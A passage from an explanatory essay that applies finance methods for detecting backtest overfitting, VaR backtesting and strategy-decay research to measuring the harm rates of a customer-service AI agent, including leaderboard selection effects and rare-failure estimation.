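| A and B | W, 8 | −8 | 4th |
| C and D | Y, 6 | 3 | 2nd |
| A and C | Z, 5 | −2 | 4th |
| B and D | Y, 5 | 4 | 2nd |
| A and D | Y, 8 | 1 | 3rd |
| B and C | Z, 7 | −4 | 4th |

The winner lands in the bottom half in four of the six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most uses, which gives 12,870 splits. They convert each rank to log-odds, which are negative for the bottom half, but this doesn't change the count.

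If all the rules are worthless, the winner is as likely to land in the top half as the bottom half. A probability near 50% therefore means choosing the best rule was no better than choosing one at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting any result with a probability above 5%. When they applied the method to the 8,800 monthly rules on random prices, they got 55%. They then planted a real effect by raising returns in the first five trading days of each month. The best ratio rose only from 1.27 to 1.54, but the probability fell to 13%.

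In one of their simulations, they adjusted every rule's returns to average exactly zero over the whole record, so a rule with positive average returns in one half had to have negative average returns in the other. That adjustment led to the simulation's probability of near 100%, so the result doesn't show that searching for a good rule is usually harmful.

A researcher can lower the method's probability estimate by leaving failed rules out of the matrix or by adding very poor ones that the winner will beat. If the backtest uses the wrong trading costs, the method will rank the rules on incorrect results. A high probability also doesn't mean that the rules are bad, since several equally good rules will change rank at random. The same would happen with several equally safe versions of a customer-service agent. To support a safety claim, the company needs to know the winner's harm rate as well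 as its rank.

### Setting a higher bar

Other methods keep the winning score but demand more of it. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compares the winner with what luck should have produced. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) shows in code how the hurdle rises with the spread of results:

hurdle = standard deviation of the ratios across all trials × E[max]

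Suppose the best of 45 independent rules had a ratio of 1.5 over five years, and the 45 ratios had a standard deviation of 0.45. The hurdle is then about 1.0. The best rule's ratio is 0.5 above it, or about 1.1 standard errors of that ratio, which corresponds to a confidence level of 87% on a bell curve. If the researcher had reported the rule as the only one tried, the hurdle would have been 0 and the confidence level above 99.9%. The full calculation also uses a larger standard error for returns with occasional crashes, which matters for strategies like the crash insurance described earlier.

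The chance that the rule works also depends on how many good rules there were to find, so it is a mistake to read the 87% as that chance. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) tests whether the best rule beats a benchmark, such as holding the shares. The researcher averages each rule's daily margin over the benchmark across the record and notes the largest average. A computer then creates thousands of alternative histories by drawing stretches of consecutive days at random from the real one. For each history, it recalculates every rule's average, subtracts that rule's real average so that no rule has a true advantage, and notes the largest result. If 20% of the alternative histories yield a largest result at least as big as the largest real average, luck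 is a plausible explanation for the winner.

White's method accounts for overlap between rules. It tests every rule on the same resampled histories, so the results of two nearly identical rules rise and fall together, and including both raises the largest result little more than including one. A company could apply the method to agents by resampling episodes instead of days and using its present agent as the benchmark. If one customer's episodes tend to go wrong together, the company would have to resample them as a group.

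In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) examine the hundreds of factors, such as company size, that economists have published as explanations for why some shares earn more than others. Researchers commonly accept a factor if its *t*-ratio, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is at least 2. Given how many factors researchers have tried, Harvey and colleagues argue that a new one needs a *t*-ratio above 3. For a trading rule, the *t*-ratio is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so the lucky winner with a Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years has a *t*-ratio of about 2.24, which would pass the old test and fail the new one.

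If someone tests 45 independent worthless rules, the chance that at least one has a z-score above 2 is about 65%, and the chance that at least one exceeds 3 is about 6%. With 1,000 rules, the chance that at least one exceeds 3 rises to about 74%, so a fixed threshold doesn't protect against a large undisclosed search.

| Method | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Minimum backtest length | Number of independent trials |
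| Cross-validation by blocks | Results over time for every trial |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Number of independent trials, spread of their results, length of the record, shape of the winner's returns |
| White's Reality Check | Results over time for every trial, and for the benchmark |
| *t*-ratio above 3 | Nothing about this search, but the threshold assumes a certain amount of searching by the whole field |

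Most of these methods depend on information that only the person who did the search has. Bailey and colleagues say in their paper on financial charlatanism that the number of trials is "almost never reported". They compare hiding it to an old fraud in which a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month after that, the swindler does the same with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, one person has seen ten correct forecasts and has no way of knowing about the other 1,023 people. White adds that a researcher who builds on other people's searches needs their results too.

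### Fifty equally bad safety settings

The same thing can happen when the customer-service company chooses between safety settings, such as different wordings of the refund policy. Suppose it tries 50 settings that all have a true harm rate of 1%, and tests each on an independent sample of 1,000 episodes. The settings will average 10 harmful episodes, with a standard deviation of about 3. The best of the 50 will typically have about 4, for a measured harm rate of 0.4%. There is a 77% chance that it will have 4 or fewer.

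The company might then announce that it has cut harm by more than half. An ordinary margin of error would not reveal the mistake. For 4 harmful episodes in 1,000, the usual calculation puts the true rate below about 0.91% with 95% confidence, which rules out the correct answer of 1%. That calculation is valid for a setting chosen in advance, but the company chose this one because it had the best result.

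Larger samples reduce the inflation, but slowly. With 10,000 episodes per setting, the winning setting would still show about 0.78%. Retesting is more efficient, because if the company runs only the winning setting on 1,000 new episodes, the expected result is 1%, no matter how many settings it tried before.

In practice the settings will probably differ, and then some of the winner's advantage is real. As a rough guide, the real share is

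variance of the true rates ÷ (variance of the true rates + variance due to luck)

If the true rates vary as much as luck makes the scores vary, about half of the winner's measured advantage is real. A winner that scores 0.4% when the average is 1% would then have a true rate of about 0.7%. The search was still worthwhile, but the company should not promise a rate of 0.4%.

### When all the settings share one log

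The company would be more likely to test all 50 settings on the same 1,000 logged conversations than to find 50,000 different ones. Sharing the conversations reduces how much luck can lower the winner's measured harm rate. Suppose that 5 of the 10 harms expected for each setting come from conversations so difficult that every setting fails on them, and the other 5 come from accidents that happen independently in each setting. The luckiest setting will typically have only about 1 accident, but it will still fail on the difficult conversations. It will show about 6 harms, or 0.6%, where independent samples would have given 0.4%.

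However, the number of awkward conversations in the log also depends partly on luck. About one log in eight would contain 2 or fewer of them instead of the expected 5, making all 50 settings look safer than they are. Correcting for the number of trials doesn't help, because the error would exist even if the company had tested only one setting. Splitting the log into blocks doesn't reveal the error either, because every block comes from the same unusually easy sample. A shared log is therefore good for comparing settings but weaker evidence for a harm rate.

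### Repairing an agent against the same log

Besides picking the best version from a list, developers usually read the failures, change the agent, and run the log again. If ten episodes went wrong, they may add an instruction for each until all ten come out right. The harm rate on the log is then zero, but the effect on new conversations depends on how many kinds of mistake the agent makes.

Suppose all the harm comes from five equally common kinds of mistake, and each repair eliminates one kind completely. Ten failures will usually include most or all of the five kinds, so the true harm rate would fall from 1% to about 0.1% on average. If there are instead a thousand equally common kinds, ten repairs eliminate about ten of them, and the true rate falls only to 0.99%. Measured harm on the log is zero in both cases, so the company needs new episodes to tell them apart.

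It's also hard to count the trials in a series of repairs. The developers may have produced thirty versions, but each was a response to the last, and different failures would have led to different versions. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* discusses a similar difficulty with guided searches, in which a program uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Bailey and colleagues advise putting only the end point of each search in the matrix. A company that repairs one agent thirty times would then have a single column and nothing to rank it against.

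The company could test the repair process itself by showing developers the failures from half of the log and measuring the result on the other half. If a coding agent writes the repairs, the company can repeat this on many splits, starting the agent fresh each time. Human developers can do it only once or twice, because they can't forget the failures they have read.

### Selection on a public leaderboard

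Picking the best of many results is a documented practice in AI evaluation. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model converts the votes into model scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over three months. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

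To see how much luck could change a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company exploits such errors when it picks the best of several scores. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the typical error is about 10 points. The better of two identical models would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

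The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the choice among different versions, and give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Part of the gap is a matter of definition. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note that criticises the simulation by Singh and colleagues, points out that it mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair criticism, and it supports the smaller figure for luck alone. (Both sides have an interest in the matter, since several of the critics work for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.)

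Arena's strongest argument is that votes keep coming in after a model's release, so luck in the original score matters less over time. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. A log of last year's customer conversations doesn't gain new data this way, so a company that used one to choose an agent would have to test that agent on later conversations to get the same correction.

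A company can also overfit by training its model to suit the people who vote, and new votes can't remove this kind of overfitting. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. Many replay tests have a similar design, though, so the result may apply to them.

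### Why image benchmarks held up better

An older result suggests that heavy reuse of a test can do surprisingly little harm. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same pictures from two collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the classifiers' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point gained on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting to the old pictures, the highest-scoring classifiers on the old test should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

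Differences in the amount of luck explain much of the contrast with finance. The standard ImageNet comparison used 50,000 pictures, so luck moves the score of a classifier that is right 75% of the time by only about 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers would gain only about 0.6 points from luck, while the real differences between old and new classifiers exceeded 20 points. In trading, real differences are small because competitors quickly copy anything that works. Image researchers also mostly changed the general design of their classifiers, which differs from writing a separate instruction for each failure in a log.

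Replay tests of agents can resemble either field. If the company compares models that break the refund policy in 5% and 15% of conversations, 1,000 episodes will easily distinguish them, and trying a few dozen settings will not distort the result much. If it compares settings whose harm rates are all near 1% on the same number of episodes, luck typically changes each measured rate by almost a third of its value, and the comparison is more like a search for trading rules. Following the method of Recht and colleagues, the company can find out which case it is in by running several of the old settings, not only the winner, on a newly collected log and checking whether the gaps between them remain.

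## What few or no recorded failures prove

Many of the harms that worry the customer-service company are far rarer than 1%, so it could replay thousands of conversations with a candidate it had chosen in advance and see none of these harms. A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends mostly on how many independent cases the company ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose the candidate fails in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

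(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of conversations, if all of them were clean. A thousand clean conversations put the limit at 0.3%. To support the claim that fewer than 2 in 10,000 conversations will end in an improper refund, the company needs 15,000 clean ones. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would turn up less than one time in twenty. Like the deflated Sharpe ratio's confidence level, it isn't the chance that the claim is true.

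A few failures raise the limit without ruining it:

| Failures found | 95% upper limit | Limit for 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ *n* | 0.105% |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ *n* | 0.170% |

All of this assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses a third of them, a clean result shows only that there were no failures of the kind it catches, and the upper limit on the true failure rate rises from 3 ÷ *n* to 4.5 ÷ *n*. For a very rare failure, the company may have too few examples to estimate what share its grader misses.

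### Why 10,000 conversations may count as 1,000

The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent, and logged conversations often aren't. Suppose the 10,000 conversations came from 500 customers who each wrote 20 times. If something about one customer's account confuses the candidate, it will probably confuse it in several of that customer's conversations. A standard correction is

effective *n* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

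where *m* is the number of conversations per customer and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 conversations are worth about 950, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 500, one for each customer.

Copied prompts have the same effect. If a button on the company's website sends "Where is my order?", a thousand of those messages test one situation a thousand times. Because a model's replies vary, the repetition measures how often the candidate fails on that message, but it provides little evidence about other messages.

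The company can't estimate ρ from a log with no failures. It could use the value for a more common mistake, or be cautious and count customers instead of conversations. It could also draw the 10,000 conversations at random from a pool of ten million. The draws would then be independent, and the rule of three would hold for that pool. The rule still wouldn't cover later failures that occur together, for example when a trick for getting refunds spreads online.

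### How OpenAI set its detection threshold

A search for new kinds of misconduct needs a different calculation, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for and could easily overlook a single case. Before inspecting live conversations with the model GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind would occur at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold". They assumed that their audit would find any kind of misconduct that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds and divided a 5% risk of error among them, leaving 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is the lowest rate at which

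Pr[fewer than 10 occurrences in *N* turns] ≤ 0.005

The sample had about 700,000 turns (a turn is one reply by the model). If a kind of misconduct is expected to occur 20 times in a sample, there is a 0.5% chance that it will occur fewer than 10 times. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000, or 0.00286%, which is about one turn in 35,000. If one occurrence were enough, instead of 10, and there were only one kind of misconduct to look for, the same formula would reduce to the rule of three and give a threshold of 3 ÷ 700,000, or about 0.0004%.

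The assumption about the audit matters most. If the audit needed 30 occurrences to notice a behaviour, the threshold would be about 0.0066%. If it couldn't recognise a certain kind of deception at all, auditing more turns wouldn't help to find it. The evidence that it can is thin, because it consists of one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

Even if the assumption holds, misconduct at a rate just below the threshold could still do a lot of harm at scale. On a service that produces a billion replies a day, it would occur about 28,000 times daily.

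For catastrophes, the numbers are much worse. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a replay of one million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

So about nine in ten such replays would be clean even though the failure exists. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the candidate has this flaw should still put the chance at about 47.5% after a clean replay. The company would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

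### Backtests as official evidence in banking

Bank supervisors have had to decide what to do with evidence this weak. Since the 1990s, many banks have summarised their trading risk in a daily figure called value-at-risk, or VaR. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against losses, so a bank whose model understated risk could hold less.

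The Basle (now spelled Basel) Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described a check on these models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The bank counts its exceptions, the days in the last 250 on which it lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions. Up to four put the model in the green zone, where nothing happens. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red. The bank's capital requirement is normally three times its VaR. That multiplier generally rises by between 0.40 and 0.85 in the yellow zone and by 1 in the red.

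In one respect this is better evidence than a replay, because the bank has to state each day's VaR before it knows the day's result. But 250 days is a small sample. The Committee published the chances of each result, assuming that exceptions are independent:

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as promised) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
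| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails at twice its stated rate still has about a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. With 1,000 days of data and a yellow zone set by the same rule, that chance would fall to about 10%, but supervisors would have to wait four years to collect the data.

The Committee created the yellow zone because it knew that no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones. A bank in that zone should expect a higher capital requirement unless it can show that its model is sound. A company could adopt a similar rule for agents, tightening an agent's permissions after an ambiguous replay result until the developers explain each failure.

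### What happened in the financial crisis

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied the daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates and trading results of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded VaR. Their average VaRs were roughly twice as large as they needed to be, partly because the trading results included fees and other income that the VaR models left out. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

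Over the whole period, however, four of the five banks had exception rates statistically compatible with the expected 1%, so a simple count would have passed their models. Almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, but years of excessive caution offset them in the overall rate.

Christoffersen's independence test, published in 1998, can detect this pattern. It compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. If exceptions are independent, the two chances should be the same. The test computes how probable the observed sequence is with one shared chance (*L*₀) and with two separate ones (*L*₁), and then

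LR = −2 × ln(*L*₀ ÷ *L*₁)

An LR value above 3.84 rejects independence at the 5% level. Suppose a model has ten exceptions in 1,000 days, exactly the number it predicted, but three of them came the day after another exception. The chance of an exception is then 30% after an exception and 0.7% after an ordinary day. LR is about 16.5, so the model clearly fails on independence even though its count is right. The test only checks for dependence on the previous day, so O'Brien and Szerszen also used one based on the gaps between exceptions. Over the full record, they rejected independence for every bank.

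Clusters matter because a bank that can absorb one bad loss may not survive several in a row. Malecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation*, considers detecting clusters perhaps more important in practice than checking the overall count. The customer-service company faces a similar danger. Its staff can investigate ten improper refunds spread over a year, but if somebody discovers a phrase that reliably gets a refund, the company might issue thousands in an afternoon, because the same model answers every customer.

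The banks' models adjusted slowly because they relied on one to five years of past market data. O'Brien and Szerszeń built simple alternatives from each bank's own profits and losses, using a method that raises the risk estimate soon after a volatile day. These alternatives also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but fewer than the banks' models, and their exceptions didn't cluster. The peer-reviewed version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), confirms this pattern and finds that the banks' VaRs were too cautious again after the crisis.

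Regulators adopted interim measures in 2009 because VaR had proved inadequate in times of high stress, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide to market-risk regulation. These included a second VaR calculated from a past period of severe losses. From 2013, banks had to leave fees and similar income out of the results used to check their VaR. In January 2016, the Basel Committee published a fuller revision that bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, because VaR takes no account of how far a loss exceeds it. Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) summarises this revision. Banks still count VaR exceptions to check their models.

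Expected shortfall is a better measure of what can ruin a bank, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of a few extreme losses. In the crisis period, O'Brien and Szerszen's own estimates of it were imprecise and too low on the days when losses exceeded VaR.

The company could easily apply the idea of stressed VaR to agents by keeping the records of its worst weeks, such as those during a wave of refund fraud, and replaying every candidate on them. That wouldn't give a harm rate for an ordinary month, but it would test for weaknesses that appear only under pressure, even after a quiet year.

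### Extrapolating from near misses

A replay that generates one reply per prefix records only whether that reply was harmful. A prefix that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries will nearly always pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

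They convert each prompt's probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The predicted probability is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

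Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look harder, but a company shouldn't promise a harm rate based on them.

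Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to obtain. In a smaller test with freely generated answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. The second assumption would fail if the worst harm had a separate cause. If an agent wipes a database only after one particular error message, and no sampled prefix contains that message, the line describes other, milder failures.

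### Making the failure common on purpose

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model would answer a fixed prompt harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

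Sampling 10,000 answers every time takes a lot of computation, so one method uses importance weighting in a new way. It creates an unsafe version of the model by altering the model's internal activity as it writes, then reweights the unsafe version's answers to represent the original model. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and the weights on those 100 average 0.0005. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. On its developers' benchmarks, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

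The brute-force figures came from 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harm. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the method works on the rarest failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low estimate for one logged message is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when the next customer asks the same thing in different words.

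Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they describe splitting the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both groups. As with the 500 customers, the effective sample size was closer to the 309 original requests than to the 7,725 rewordings.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a related method on much rarer events, including some with probabilities near one in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, and retrained a copy of the model to make each event more common. For one type of event with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The 95th-percentile error for events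 this rare still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, on the smaller of the two models. Both models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues also explain how such estimates can fail. The altered model may learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect others that the original model would use. As with the reweighting of long episodes, the estimate then depends on a few rare samples with very large weights and usually comes out too low. A company that saw only the low estimates might take their agreement with one another as a sign of accuracy.

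Companies that rent a model from its developer usually can't alter it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of failure from the model's answers alone, and applies it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each stage keeps the prompts that have produced the worst behaviour so far and searches for similar prompts that produce worse. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final group produce behaviour bad enough to count as a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

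This requires behaviour that gets worse by degrees, such as the excessively long answers that Eshra and colleagues measured for the two commercial models. For a failure such as deleting a database, the tester would need a way to score how close the agent came to doing it. The prompts were also artificial, built from word fragments that a random procedure selected, and Eshra and colleagues say that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

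## How backtested strategies fared afterwards

Finance researchers have compared the backtests of hundreds of trading strategies with what the same strategies earned later. The later results were usually much worse, and researchers disagree about why. The customer-service company needs to know the reason because some of the possible causes exist mainly in markets.

### From the backtest to live trading

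In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) followed 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on the online platform Quantopian. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. Picking algorithms by their backtested Sharpe ratio would have worked little better than picking at random. Algorithms that had been backtested more often also fell further short of their backtest results, as one would expect if overfitting caused the shortfall.

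Professionals' strategies also did worse live than in backtests. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients. It found that the median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio when it went live. The median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use, according to LeCompte's summary in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Only 18 of the 215 did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio, meaning they earned less than the safe rate, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017).

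The financial crisis might have caused much of this, so Suhonen and colleagues also ran the comparison using only the three years before and after each launch. The median fall was still 62%. The most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. That also suggests overfitting, since a rule with many settings is easier to fit to chance patterns in one historical record.

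*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), a newer and larger study, attributes more of the fall in returns to how well similar strategies had been doing before launch. It examined 1,726 strategies from ten financial institutions, scaled to the same volatility. Their average return fell from 4.1% in the last year of the backtest to 1.0% in the first live year. Returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points among the fifth of strategies launched after the weakest conditions for their type, but fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths launched after the strongest conditions.

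Liu concludes that the backtests mostly recorded good times for a type of strategy rather than anything special about the individual strategy. The pattern across launch conditions supports this, but the regressions are less convincing. In one of them, a strategy's backtest predicts its live return about four times as strongly as it predicts its lead over similar strategies, but the live return is scaled for volatility and the lead isn't, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. In another, the sign of the result implies that strategies launched in good times lost less ground to their peers, which is the opposite of what the paper says.

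### Telling the causes apart

A strategy can perform worse than its backtest because its designers overfitted it, because other people reacted to it, or because the world changed for unrelated reasons. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the later returns.

| Cause | When returns should fall | Where they should fall most |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | As soon as the data used to choose the rule ends | Complex rules, and rules picked from many trials |
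| Other people's reactions | After others learn of the rule | Where the rule is cheap to copy |
| A change in the world | At a date unrelated to the rule's discovery | Across all rules that relied on the old conditions |

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff collected 97 company characteristics, such as size or recent performance, that published research had found to predict share returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. They then compared returns over three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the gap between the end of that data and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication.

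The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original data. It earned 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication. The original researchers had not used any of the later data, so the full effect of overfitting should appear as soon as the original data ends. A few traders may have read the research before publication and caused part of the 26% drop, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting can explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from its publication and traded on it.

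McLean and Pontiff also found signs of that trading. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more heavily and bet more against the ones expected to do badly. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that relied on shares with low trading costs. To check whether markets had become more efficient overall, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, which removes any change that affects all of them equally. The fall in returns after publication was still 53%.

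In the first 12 months after the original data ended, returns were about as high as before. This is evidence against the overfitting explanation, because an effect that existed only by chance should have vanished immediately. Estimates for a single year are noisy, though, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by about 43% after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in this drop across strategies, with newer strategies falling more. That fits either overfitting or copying by traders, since recent researchers have tried more rules and recent traders copy faster. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. These included the number of operations needed to calculate the signal and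 how much the original result depended on a few observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit the strategy added almost nothing.

The two findings are compatible, because McLean and Pontiff mainly studied the average fall in returns, while Falck and colleagues studied the differences between strategies. If copying lowers the returns of all published strategies by a similar amount, it will explain much of the average fall but little of the differences.

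### Why most of the effects still replicate

These falls have led some economists to doubt the whole field. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reply in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* that most published factors can be replicated. They start from a study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of factors had returns statistically distinguishable from zero, and then change the test one step at a time.

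| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more factors, different construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors for which the original study reported no significant effect | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return that market risk alone would explain | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for testing many factors | 75.6% |
| Estimate all factors together in one statistical model | 82.4% |

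The last figure stays at 82.4% when they add data from 93 countries. The biggest disagreement is therefore about what a factor has to do to pass. Jensen and colleagues argue that the adjustment for market risk is essential, because the theories behind some factors predict a good return for the risk taken, not a high return. That is reasonable, although an investor who can't borrow or bet against shares may care more about the raw return. (Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.)

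The replication result from Jensen and colleagues is consistent with the falls in returns that McLean and Pontiff measured. A factor whose return drops from 6% a year to 3% still replicates if 3% is clearly above zero. Jensen and colleagues point out that some shrinkage is normal, because anyone who starts out sceptical should expect the true effect to lie between zero and the measured one. They also found that the actual decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, perhaps because of copying or overfitting.

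Similarly, the company's candidate may still be safer than the current agent after release, even if both do more harm than the replay predicted.

### Regime shifts and late detection

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. In 2001, for example, US stock exchanges finished switching from prices in fractions of a dollar to prices in cents, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) lists this switch among the reasons why a family of trading strategies became less profitable. Backtests on prices from the 1990s could not have shown this effect.

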